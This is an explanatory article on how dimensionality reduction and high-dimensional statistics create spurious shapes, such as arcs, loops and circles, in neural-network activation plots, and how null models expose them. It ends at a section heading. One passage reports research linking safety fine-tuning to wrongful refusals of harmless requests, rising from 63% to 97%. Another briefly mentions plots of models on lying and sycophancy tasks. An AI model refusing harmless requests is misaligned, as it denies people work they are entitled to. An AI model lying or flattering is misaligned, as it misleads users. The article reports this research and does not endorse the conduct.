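# Spurious geometric structure from dimensionality reduction and high-dimensional statistics

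## What the methods do and why high-dimensional data misleads

Spurious geometric structure is a pattern in a plot or measurement, such as a curve, a cluster or a right angle, that the method of analysis or the number of dimensions would produce regardless of what the data describe. It has become a practical problem for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because much of the field's evidence is now geometric. Researchers report that a language model arranges the months in a circle or the numbers along a spiral, and they treat the arrangement as a clue to what the model has learned. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases a network with random weights, or a list of unrelated words, produces much the same picture.

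### Activations as points

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. If the list has 4,096 entries, we can treat them as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space, so a thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points.

In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream. This is a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), to which each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts its size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The paper also points out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that connects to it, without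 changing the model's behavior. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything. Rotation preserves distances and angles, and therefore the shapes they define, which is a good reason to study geometry.

The other reason is historical. In 2013 researchers noticed that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) covers the modern form of this idea, the hypothesis that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It counts 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. In the findings it lists, sentiment, latitude and truthfulness lie along straight directions, but days and months lie on circles and numbers on spirals. *Sky sphere representation in language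 models* (2026) reports a sphere in six of seven open models, where a linear readout placed stars and constellations on the sky with lowest median errors of between 12 and 21 degrees. Such shapes are appealing because they offer compact, testable guesses about how a network computes, such as how a circle of months might let it work out that January is three months after October.

Nobody can look at 4,096 dimensions directly, so people always interpret activations through some method, and every method loses some information.

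### What each method keeps and throws away

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of points and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Researchers usually plot the first two or three of these components. No other linear projection onto the same number of dimensions keeps more of the variance. PCA can be computed from the Gram matrix alone, which is the table of inner products between the points after their average has been subtracted. The plot leaves out the variance along all the other components, which can be nearly all of the total. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 dimensions. The first two components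 together had an explained variance (share of the total variance) of 6.6%. Two paragraphs that overlap in a plot of these components may lie far apart along the third.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) starts from the distances between points and works out which points are near neighbours. It then shifts dots around on a plane until the neighbours there match the neighbours in the original space as well as it can manage. A setting named perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. The method gives up the distances themselves, so the gap between two clusters on the page is no guide to the gap between them in the data. A different starting layout can also end in a different plot.

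UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has the same aim. It builds a graph that links each point to its near neighbours, then makes linked dots attract each other while all dots repel. The attraction is stronger than in t-SNE, so groups are tighter. With the Wikipedia vectors, de Bodt and colleagues got large, cleanly separated clusters from UMAP, while t-SNE emphasised small ones, such as individual countries within a larger group about countries. Like t-SNE, UMAP gives up accuracy in the long distances.

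A linear probe is a weight vector w and a constant b, trained on labeled activations so that w·x + b predicts the label of activation x as accurately as possible. The label may be a class (positive or negative review) or a number (a year). The probe ignores every direction except w, so it doesn't measure how much of the activation relates to the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from a speech model tuned to identify speakers. Probes could still recover phonetic information from the model's top layers with fair accuracy, yet phonetic features accounted for a negligible share of the variance there. A PCA plot of those layers could easily show no trace of phonetics, even with both methods working correctly.

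Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It involves no optimisation and ignores the vectors' lengths, but it depends on where the origin lies. Adding the same vector to every activation changes all the cosines, even though the points keep their positions relative to one another. The old analogy tests relied on cosine similarity. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", one computes king − man + woman and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, had an accuracy of 75% on one collection of such questions and under 30% on a larger one.

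### Right angles and equal distances

Intuitions from the plane fail in high dimension, and two of the failures account for a good deal of trouble.

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d if every direction is equally likely. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and scale the second vector to length 1, the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. At d = 2048, the width of Google's small language model Gemma 2B, the standard deviation is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs fall within two and a half degrees of a right angle.

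Random high-dimensional vectors are therefore usually nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.02 between the vectors for two concepts is no evidence that the network keeps those concepts apart. A cosine of 0.3 is more than thirteen standard deviations from zero, the mean for random vectors, even though it would look weak as an ordinary correlation.

If two points are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, each coordinate of their difference has variance 2. The squared distance between them therefore averages 2d, and the typical distance grows like √(2d). Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005) showed in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* that the spread of the distance stays bounded as d increases. The exact figures follow from the chi distribution, which describes the length of a standard Gaussian vector.

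| Dimensions | Mean distance | Standard deviation of distance | Spread relative to mean | Standard deviation of cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.93 | 52% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 14.11 | 1.00 | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 90.50 | 1.00 | 1.1% | 0.016 |

In the plane, one pair of random points can easily be ten times as far apart as another. For standard Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of pairs are between 88.5 and 92.5 apart. Points that are all equally far from one another form the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four. Hall and colleagues illustrated this by drawing ten samples of three Gaussian points each in 2, 20, 200 and 20,000 dimensions and rotating all the triangles into the same position. In 2 dimensions the points were widely scattered. By 20 they had begun to gather around the corners of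 an equilateral triangle, and at 20,000 they were closer still. Almost all the remaining randomness is in the simplex's orientation. The original proof assumed that the coordinates were close to independent, but Ahn, Marron and colleagues (2007) got an equivalent result from weaker assumptions in *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions*.

At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another. A two-dimensional plot of a hundred nearly equidistant points therefore has to show some pairs as close and others as distant, even though the data contain almost no such difference. Which pairs end up close depends on tiny fluctuations in the data and on the method. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any plot t-SNE can produce can come from data arbitrarily close to a regular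 simplex, in which all points are equidistant.

*How high is 'high'?* (Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) shows that near-orthogonality depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, rather than on d alone. If all directions vary equally, the intrinsic dimension equals d. If one direction holds half of the variance, it is 2, even in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a typical inner product between two random points is then about half their mean squared length. So 1/√d is a benchmark for vectors with no preferred direction, and activations can be far from that case.

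Real shape can also survive the noise. In the model that Sansford and colleagues analyse, independent noise adds nearly the same constant to every squared distance between different points, so the differences due to the underlying shape remain. They simulated a thousand noisy points along a closed curve, and the loop became clearer as the number of dimensions rose from 3 to 8 to 20, because the extra coordinates provided independent evidence about the same curve.

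### Three claims behind one picture

When a plot of activations shows a loop, a researcher may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the loop is in the plot, which anyone can confirm by looking. A stronger claim is that the activations lie near a closed loop in the full space, including the dimensions the plot leaves out. The strongest is that the network uses the loop, so that later layers depend on it and changing it would change the output. Papers switch between these claims, often within a paragraph, but each stronger claim needs new evidence.

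A high linear probe score may not reveal the geometry of a network's activations. In a simulation for *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables, whose values they knew, through a fixed scrambling function and then through a small network. They either trained the network to recover the variables or left its weights random. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the variables almost perfectly in both cases. They then measured how much of the variance in the network's features the two variables could explain. The share was 99% in a wide trained network with a penalty on large weights, but levelled off near 20% in the random one. When plotted against the decoded variables, the trained features formed a flat sheet and the random features formed a saddle. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge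 that this second measure would also be low for a variable that a network faithfully encodes along a curve.

Information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it, and showing use is harder than showing presence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from neuroscience. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predict how the person will categorise it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) grades the evidence for models that control robots. The weakest evidence is that a probe can extract a signal from data like its training data. Stronger evidence is that the same probe still works, without retraining, after a deliberate change to the input. Neither shows that the model uses the signal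 for its decisions, which requires editing the signal and checking whether the actions change.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) follows the whole sequence, from probing to intervention, for one small skill: breaking lines of text in the right place. The researchers trained probes to predict how many characters the current line held, and applied PCA to the average activation for each count. The averages fitted an ideal helix fairly well (R² = 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Deleting the top principal components made the model's line breaks much worse, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace did little or nothing.

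That is strong evidence that the model uses the subspace, but weaker evidence about the helix, since deleting the subspace removes the character counts whatever curve they lie on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same objection to an experiment on circular features. Transplanting the circular subspace from one input to another reproduced most of the effect, which shows that the subspace suffices under that test but not that the model computes with a circle. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) sensibly treats the subspace as locating a concept and the shape inside it as a candidate for the structure that the model computes with. Moving activations along the curve comes closer to testing the shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving them this way, from the centre of one group of tokens towards another, changed the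 output smoothly and predictably. This result would support the curve itself if paths that leave it worked less well.

### Artefacts and null models

An artefact is a pattern that the analysis would produce even if the structure researchers infer from it were absent. Whether a pattern is an artefact depends on the claim it is used to support. For example, two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost at right angles. That is a real property of the vectors, but it becomes an artefact when someone cites it as evidence that the network has learned to separate two concepts. Artefacts can therefore arise in the plot, in the activations themselves, or in an experiment on whether the network uses the structure.

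Running an analysis on a null model shows what it would produce even if the claimed structure were absent. A null model is data or a network that lacks that structure but otherwise matches the real case. In the best-known example, from 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis of the time returned "active" spots in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does the same with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with some success.

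The correlations are less worrying than the probe result, because a standard correction for the number of tests would remove them. A network with random weights still passes along which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment, so a probe can beat chance by a real margin even if the network has learned nothing. Detecting this requires comparing the probe with one trained on a random network, not just with chance. The right null depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels, for instance, tests whether a probe's accuracy is related to the labels, but not whether training put the information there.

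If a null model reproduces a pattern, the pattern is no longer evidence of structure, though the structure may still exist. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, the trained network had the flat sheet, but the random network matched it on probe accuracy. A reader who looked only at probe accuracy might have concluded that the trained network had nothing special to find.

A plot can also show real structure and an artefact together. de Bodt and colleagues plotted the genotypes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. UMAP and t-SNE grouped them into clusters that correspond to recent shared ancestry. But a child whose parents come from different continents may land inside one of the clusters instead of between them, so the methods can make the separation look sharper than it is. PCA of the same genotypes placed many Central and South American people between the clusters, consistent with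 their mixed European, African and indigenous ancestry.

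## Random walks that PCA draws as smooth curves

A random walk is a path in which each step goes in a random direction, regardless of the steps before it. If a walk has many more dimensions than steps, PCA turns it into a smooth curve that is almost the same whichever directions the steps took. This matters when plotting a sequence of high-dimensional vectors with PCA, such as a network's parameters during training or a token's activations from layer to layer.

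In 2016, Eliana Lorch proposed plotting a network's training by saving its parameters at intervals, running PCA on the saved copies and drawing the path through the leading components. According to the blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), Lorch found oscillations that were hard to explain. Some of the plots were Lissajous curves, which arise when each coordinate is a sinusoid of a different frequency. Another group used the method in 2018 and noted that the first two components accounted for most of the variance.

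Both observations have the same explanation. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that a random walk has both properties. They extended, and in places corrected, a 2017 argument by James Moore and Hasan Ahmed about the evolution of influenza.

### How random steps become cosines

Suppose a walk starts at the origin and takes n steps ξ₁, …, ξₙ in d dimensions. The steps are independent, with mean zero and an average squared length of 1, and the position after t steps is xₜ = ξ₁ + … + ξₜ. We can compute PCA from the Gram matrix of the positions alone, so we need that matrix and its eigenvectors.

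If d is much larger than n, the steps are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors in high dimension tend to be. The inner product of two different steps is close to 0, and that of a step with itself is close to 1.

The positions xₛ and xₜ have their first min(s, t) steps in common, and all the other pairs of steps contribute almost nothing to their inner product, so xₛ·xₜ ≈ min(s, t). The matrix with entries min(s, t) is LLᵀ, where the summation matrix L has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. This matrix doesn't depend on the random directions of the steps, so any two such walks have nearly the same Gram matrix and nearly the same PCA plot.

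PCA first subtracts the walk's average position, which gives a centred Gram matrix G. If u is a unit eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the walk's coordinate along the corresponding principal component at time t is √λ·u(t). Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found the eigenvectors by showing that for large n the matrices involved behave like circulant matrices. Each row of a circulant matrix is the row above shifted by one place, and its eigenvectors are sinusoids.

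There is also a more direct route. On vectors whose entries sum to zero, the inverse of G is the second-difference matrix, which replaces each entry v(t) with 2v(t) − v(t−1) − v(t+1). (At the two ends it takes the difference from the only neighbour.) This operation rescales certain cosines and otherwise leaves them alone:

uₖ(t) ∝ cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for k = 1, 2, …, n − 1

The scale factor is 2(1 − cos(πk/n)), and the eigenvalue of G is its reciprocal:

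λₖ = 1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n²/(π²k²) when k is much smaller than n

The total variance is the sum of the diagonal of G, which is (n² − 1)/6, or about n²/6. Dividing by it gives the share of variance that component k explains:

ρₖ = 6/(π²k²)

The paper starts from a different total, n(n + 1)/2, which is the sum of the diagonal before centring and is about three times too large. It then rescales the shares to add up to 1, which gives the same formula. It rounds the first component's share to 60% and the combined share of the first two to 80%, where the formula gives 60.8% and 76.0%.

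| Component | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 89.0% |

The walk has no favoured directions, although a researcher who found 76% of the variance in two components out of thousands might well conclude that it had two. The squared movement along component k, summed over the whole walk, is λₖ × (1/λₖ) = 1 for every k. In a walk with 1,000 positions, the first component therefore has only 0.1% of the squared movement, even though it has 61% of the variance. Its variance is large because movement along it keeps the same sign from start to finish and accumulates, while movement along later components reverses.

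### Parabolas and false loops

Write θ = πt/n, which runs from 0 at the start of the walk to π at the end. Since √λₖ shrinks like 1/k, the first three coordinates are A cos θ, (A/2) cos 2θ and (A/3) cos 3θ, where A depends only on the length of the walk. Call the first coordinate x and the second y. The identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 then gives

y = x²/A − A/2

which is a parabola. The identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ makes the third component a cubic in the first, with one hump and one dip.

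Every step of the random walk has the same typical length, but these curves can make it look like a process with distinct stages. The first coordinate moves steadily from one end to the other, as if it measured progress. The second goes out and comes back, like a phase that the process enters and leaves. The points also bunch at both ends of the parabola, because a cosine is flat at 0 and π. This bunching can look like a slow start followed by rapid change and then convergence.

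The plot of component 3 against component 2 is more misleading because it contains a loop. The curve crosses itself where the walk has completed one sixth and five sixths of its steps. In the full space, those two points are √(2n/3) apart, or 82% of the typical distance between the start and end of the walk, so the walk doesn't return to its earlier position as the plot suggests.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Along the first five components, the simulated path generally differed from the predicted cosine by less than the width of the plotted line. The share of variance in each component also matched the prediction, except among the last, smallest components. The steps need not be Gaussian or equally likely in every direction, provided they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. When this condition was not met, with 1,000 steps in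 1,000 dimensions and a random covariance matrix, the curves were noisier but still recognisably Lissajous curves.

The effect depends on fitting the components to the walk itself. Projecting the same walk onto two random directions gives an ordinary ragged walk in the plane. PCA instead finds the few directions, out of thousands, along which this walk happened to drift furthest.

### Momentum, a central pull and real training

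Training is not a pure random walk, so the paper also covers two versions that are more realistic. One is a walk with momentum, in which each step keeps a fraction γ of the previous one, as in the usual method for training image networks. For very long walks, each component's share of the variance is exactly the same as without momentum. In shorter walks, momentum moves even more of the variance into the leading components.

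The other version adds a pull towards a centre: xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ. At first the pull is too weak to matter, and the path behaves like an ordinary random walk. After about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, the pull balances the outward drift, and the path then wanders over a sphere around the centre. With α = 0.01, this takes about 50 steps, and the sphere's radius is about seven step lengths. In high dimensions the path almost never returns to the centre, even though every step is biased towards it.

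In 1,000-step simulations, the plots for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to those of a free walk, while those for α = 0.1 looked nothing like them. A real loss landscape is steep in some directions and flat in others. The path drifts furthest along the flat directions, so they come to dominate PCA, and in those directions the path looks like a free walk again.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared the theory with two real training runs. In one, they trained a linear model for 10,000 steps to classify the small images in the CIFAR-10 collection. In the other, they trained ResNet-50-v2, an image network with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection. PCA on 25 million parameters was infeasible, so they first projected them randomly into 30,000 dimensions.

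The linear model moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk at the start of training. By the middle, its variance had evened out across the components after the first, as in a random walk pulled toward a center. ResNet-50-v2 stayed closer to a free random walk, and in the middle of training its plots looked almost the same as the simulated ones. The main difference was that its first component held more variance than the formula predicts, especially at the end of training. The ends of the parabola also turned slightly outwards. Both differences suggest a steady drift in one direction on top of the random steps.

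By the end of training, ResNet-50-v2 classified about 71% of the validation images correctly, so it had learned something. A PCA plot that matches a random walk is therefore no evidence that a process has no direction. The parabola would look much the same either way, and the information about training is in the departures from it.

People who use random sampling to explore the parameters around a trained network can make the same mistake. Even an unbiased sampler will appear to move in a consistent direction along the first component, so this pattern is not evidence of a hidden drift.

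### Paths through the layers of a transformer

In the residual stream, the activation after several layers is the token's starting vector plus a sum of updates, so the same summation matrix L applies, with layers in place of time steps.

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each layer makes two updates, one from attention and one from its feed-forward part, so a token's path has about 64 steps. With 64 dimensions per step, random updates would be nearly orthogonal, and 32 layers are enough for the formula to hold. For a path of 33 positions with exactly orthogonal steps, the first component's share of the variance is 60.9%, compared with 60.8% in the limit. If a model's layers added random vectors of equal length to the stream, PCA would therefore show a smooth arc with the layers in perfect order.

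Real updates, however, differ in length. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the average length of the residual stream in a Llama model grew about a hundredfold from the first layer to the last. If it grows by the same factor at each of 32 layers and the updates are orthogonal, the first half of the layers contributes about 1% of the final squared length, and the last five contribute 77%. The min(s, t) in the derivation then becomes the summed squared length of the first min(s, t) updates. On the plot, the early layers bunch together and the late ones spread out, even though the updates still have no preferred direction.

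A null model for a layer trajectory should therefore keep the measured length of every update and randomise only its direction. Otherwise a researcher may mistake an effect of growing update lengths for a finding about their directions.

If PCA covers many prompts at once, independent random walks would not all appear as the same arc, because they would drift in different directions and no single plane could show them all that way. A common arc therefore shows that the prompts have updates in common. This regularity is real but may be uninteresting, since it would also appear if each layer added its own arbitrary vector to every prompt. A fair null model would draw one random direction per layer for all the prompts, then add random variation for each prompt, with both parts matched in length to the real updates.

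Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, made this kind of plot for Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 text samples, before each attention and feed-forward sublayer, which gave 64 positions per sample. PCA showed a consistent curved path, and they described the dynamics as remarkably low-dimensional. They also reported that the cosine between successive positions rises with depth. It rises in a random walk with equal steps too. There, the cosine between positions t and t + 1 is about √(t/(t + 1)), which increases from 0.71 at t = 1 to 0.99 at t = 63.

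Their control was to shuffle the order of the layers, but another of their measurements shows that this isn't enough. For each coordinate of the stream, they plotted its value against its gradient across layers and counted the path's rotations. The average was 10.74, against roughly zero after shuffling. But a point on such a plot moves right when the gradient is positive and left when it is negative, so any continuous path tends to circle clockwise. Take one coordinate of a Gaussian random walk with 64 positions, and define the gradient as half the difference between the two neighbouring values. The path turns by π/(2√2) radians on average at each of its 62 bends, or about 11 rotations in total, which is close to the observed number. The shuffled control can't rule out a random walk, because shuffling destroys the continuity that a random walk also has.

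Fernando and Guitchounts have better evidence from an experiment in which they moved the residual stream to other points of the PCA plane and let the model continue. The path tended to recover after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, but moves at layer 0 or 31 often sent it far off. If the updates didn't depend on the current position, a displaced path would stay displaced by the same amount, so a real recovery can't come from a random walk. The moves were drastic, though, because each one rebuilt the whole activation from two components and discarded the rest.

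Liu and colleagues saw similar curves in three Llama models and took the smooth, layer-ordered path as structure that their method had revealed. The main text doesn't compare the path with a random walk, and a walk with growing steps would have the same order and outward spread. Their more interesting result, which doesn't depend on the smoothness, comes from fine-tuning models on data with increasing proportions of safety examples, in which the model refuses a harmful request. They compared the direction of the third principal component in each model with that in a model trained without any such examples. As the proportion rose from none to all, the cosine between the two directions fell from 1.0 to 0.75, and wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 63% to 97%. A random walk doesn't predict this link with refusals, but the link doesn't show that the change in direction causes them.

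Some recent papers use PCA in ways less prone to this problem. *Representations in Motion* (2026) plots every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for tasks such as lying and sycophancy, but uses the plots only as illustrations and computes its cosines and rotations in the full space. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) tracks a model's hidden states as it reasons toward an answer. It fits the components jointly to those states, the original model's states, and the whole word embedding table, so the plane isn't fitted to any single path.

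*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) pooled about 9,800 sentence-by-sentence reasoning paths from eight models. The first 40 principal components held about half of the variance, and the other half lies outside the space the paper models. In a single long random walk, 40 components would hold 98% of the variance, so pooling thousands of short paths evidently removes most of the artificial concentration.

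### Comparisons with a matched random walk

A few papers have compared real paths directly with random walks, with mixed results. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, took the path of a word through the layers of BERT and eleven other models. For each path, they generated 1,000 artificial ones with the same step lengths but random directions. They measured the angles between successive steps and counted those more than 10° from a right angle. There were 45 among 1,100 angles in the base version of BERT and 633 among 2,300 in the large version. The random paths had none for either version.

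So the updates are not random vectors spread evenly over all dimensions. Di Sipio and colleagues take this as evidence that the space of representations is curved, but that doesn't follow, because their null model treats every direction as equally likely and real updates may use far fewer directions. Random steps confined to about 130 of BERT's 768 dimensions would produce roughly the counts seen in the base version. The large version is harder to explain this way, because 527 of its unusual angles were below 80° and only 106 were above 100°, whereas random steps would give similar numbers of both.

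They also compared the length of each path with the straight-line distance between its ends. The ratio averaged 5.29 in the base version of BERT and 3.42 in the random paths, so BERT's later updates must partly undo the earlier ones. This may be because BERT rescales its activations after every layer, which keeps their lengths similar and so keeps the path near a sphere. A path constrained in this way doubles back more than a free walk does.

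In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) tested whether an activation's update depends on its current position. The data were 25,268 average paths through Pythia-160M, a small open language model, one for each token the model was about to predict. Quemy scaled every layer's cloud of points to the same size before fitting the components, to account for the growth in activation length. The null models drew each update from a fixed Gaussian that ignored the current position, and one of them matched the average and spread of the updates at each layer. A model based on nearby positions predicted unseen updates better than this null at all twelve transitions between layers. This is good evidence against a random walk whose steps ignore the current position, even one with the correct drift.

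Quemy also found a different PCA artefact. In the first 16 components, the updates seemed to depend on position in a clearly nonlinear way. Quemy built an artificial flow that was linear in all 768 dimensions, apart from random noise, and analysed it in the same 16 components. This flow showed 88% as much apparent nonlinearity, so most of the effect came from the shape of the cloud and the projection rather than from what the layers do to these average paths.

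Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) make the clearest use of a random-walk null in *Progressive Cramming*, which studies a different kind of path. They optimised a single input vector until a frozen language model could reproduce a given text from it, then lengthened the text by one token and optimised again. The successive vectors form a path, and between 13 and 83 principal components explained 99% of its variance, in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To test how much of this concentration a random walk would also show, they shuffled the lengths of the real jumps, gave them random directions and added them up into a new path.

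| Model | Average number of positions | Components for 99%, real path | Components for 99%, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 |

In the three smaller models, most of the low dimensionality is what any random walk would have. In the largest model, the real path takes up more dimensions than the random one. Without the null, a reader would have taken 83 dimensions out of 4,096 as a sign of simple underlying structure. The bottom row also shows why the null has to match the real path's step lengths. A long random walk with equal steps needs about 61 components to reach 99% of the variance, while one with the real path's uneven steps needs 51.

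### Turning points that mark real stages

The bend in a PCA curve can reflect a real change. A process that changes course halfway will also have a second component that goes out and comes back, so dismissing every parabola as an artefact would miss these cases.

The best example is from Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from input-output pairs and predict the next output. The training rules came from a fixed set of M, so a model could either memorise the set or learn ridge regression, which also works for new rules. The researchers recorded the outputs of models with many values of M throughout training and ran a single PCA on all the outputs.

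For M between 16 and 128, the paths first bent towards ridge regression and then turned away to the memorised solution. According to an appendix, random walks also produce turning points, so interpreting one requires independent evidence. Here, the evidence was that the second component turned at about the point in training where the model's error on new rules was lowest, after which the error rose again. That point came after 2,570 of 150,000 training steps for M = 16 and after 14,700 for M = 128. A random walk would not explain why the bend moved with M or why it agreed with an error measured on separate data.

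The position of ridge regression in the plot is further evidence. Carroll and colleagues calculated the outputs of exact ridge regression and projected them into the same plane, which they had fitted without using those outputs. The paths bent towards the projected point, and for large M they went straight to it and stayed there.

They also suggest why PCA might line up with real stages. The first component of a time series tends to track how far the process has developed, which can differ greatly from the time elapsed. If most of the change happens early in training, the first component moves quickly at first and slowly afterwards. The bend in the second component would tend to fall near the middle of the development, where a process with two main stages would switch between them. It is still a conjecture that this holds in general.

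Its weak point is that "the middle" depends partly on which checkpoints a researcher saves. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others that were dense early in training. The curves hardly changed when they kept only the dense early set, but changed noticeably when they kept only the evenly spaced ones.

Evidence for stages in training can also come from methods that don't use PCA. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient of transformers during training in two settings. This coefficient measures how sensitive a network's error is to small changes in its parameters. Changes in the coefficient divided training into stages, most of which coincided with interpretable changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour.

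## Circles of months and curves of years in language models

PCA of a random walk gives sinusoids because nearby positions in the walk are more similar than distant ones. Language models' representations of days, months and years follow a similar pattern, and PCA turns them into circles and waves, which are among the best-known pictures in interpretability.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped directions that were close in angle, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order for one group of directions. The months and the years of the twentieth century also lay around circles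 in order for other groups. Mistral 7B, an open language model, had circles of days and months.

Longer sequences form open curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, counts the characters in a line of text. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a rippled curve that twists through six dimensions. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, plotted a similar curve for the years 1700 to 2020 in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

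### Why smooth similarity gives sinusoids

Suppose the inner product of two months' vectors depends only on how far apart the months are in the yearly cycle. January and March then have the same inner product as June and August, so the Gram matrix is circulant, with each row a shifted copy of the one above. Shifting a sinusoid gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles in a year.

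If c(r) is the inner product of two months r places apart, the eigenvalue for f cycles per year is

λ_f = Σ c(r) cos(2πfr/12), summed over r = 0, 1, …, 11

The sine and cosine of one frequency have the same eigenvalue. Together they put month j at the angle 2πfj/12 on a circle of radius √(λ_f/6). (The exception is f = 6, where the sine is zero everywhere and the cosine alternates between 1 and −1.)

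As an example, give every month a vector of length 1 and let the inner product halve with each month of separation, counted the shorter way round. It is 1/2 for neighbours, 1/4 for months two apart and 1/64 for opposite months such as January and July. Centring removes the constant eigenvector and leaves these components:

| Cycles per year | Number of components | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
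|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 43.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 21.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.61 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.42 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.36 | 8.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 3.6% |

In a plot of the first two components, the months lie in order and evenly spaced around a circle. The third component completes two cycles in a year, so in three dimensions the circle bends into the rim of a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found this shape in real month vectors and named it after Pringles crisps.

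The plot makes the data look much more circular than they are. On the circle, January is 3.9 times as far from July as from February. In the full space it is only 1.4 times as far, and months three or more places apart are all separated by nearly the same distance. The difference comes from the 56% of the variance that the plot leaves out.

An open sequence such as the years doesn't wrap around, so its Gram matrix is constant along each diagonal but not circulant, and its eigenvectors are only approximately sinusoids. For exponentially decaying similarity, Karkada and colleagues found the exact solution in the limit of many closely spaced points. The components are sines and cosines, apart from a constant offset, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles over the sequence. The first two form an open horseshoe, much like the random walk's parabola, and the later ones add ripples. If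 the similarity decays slowly enough to be almost linear, the solution becomes the cosines of the random walk.

### Oscillations from signals that do not oscillate

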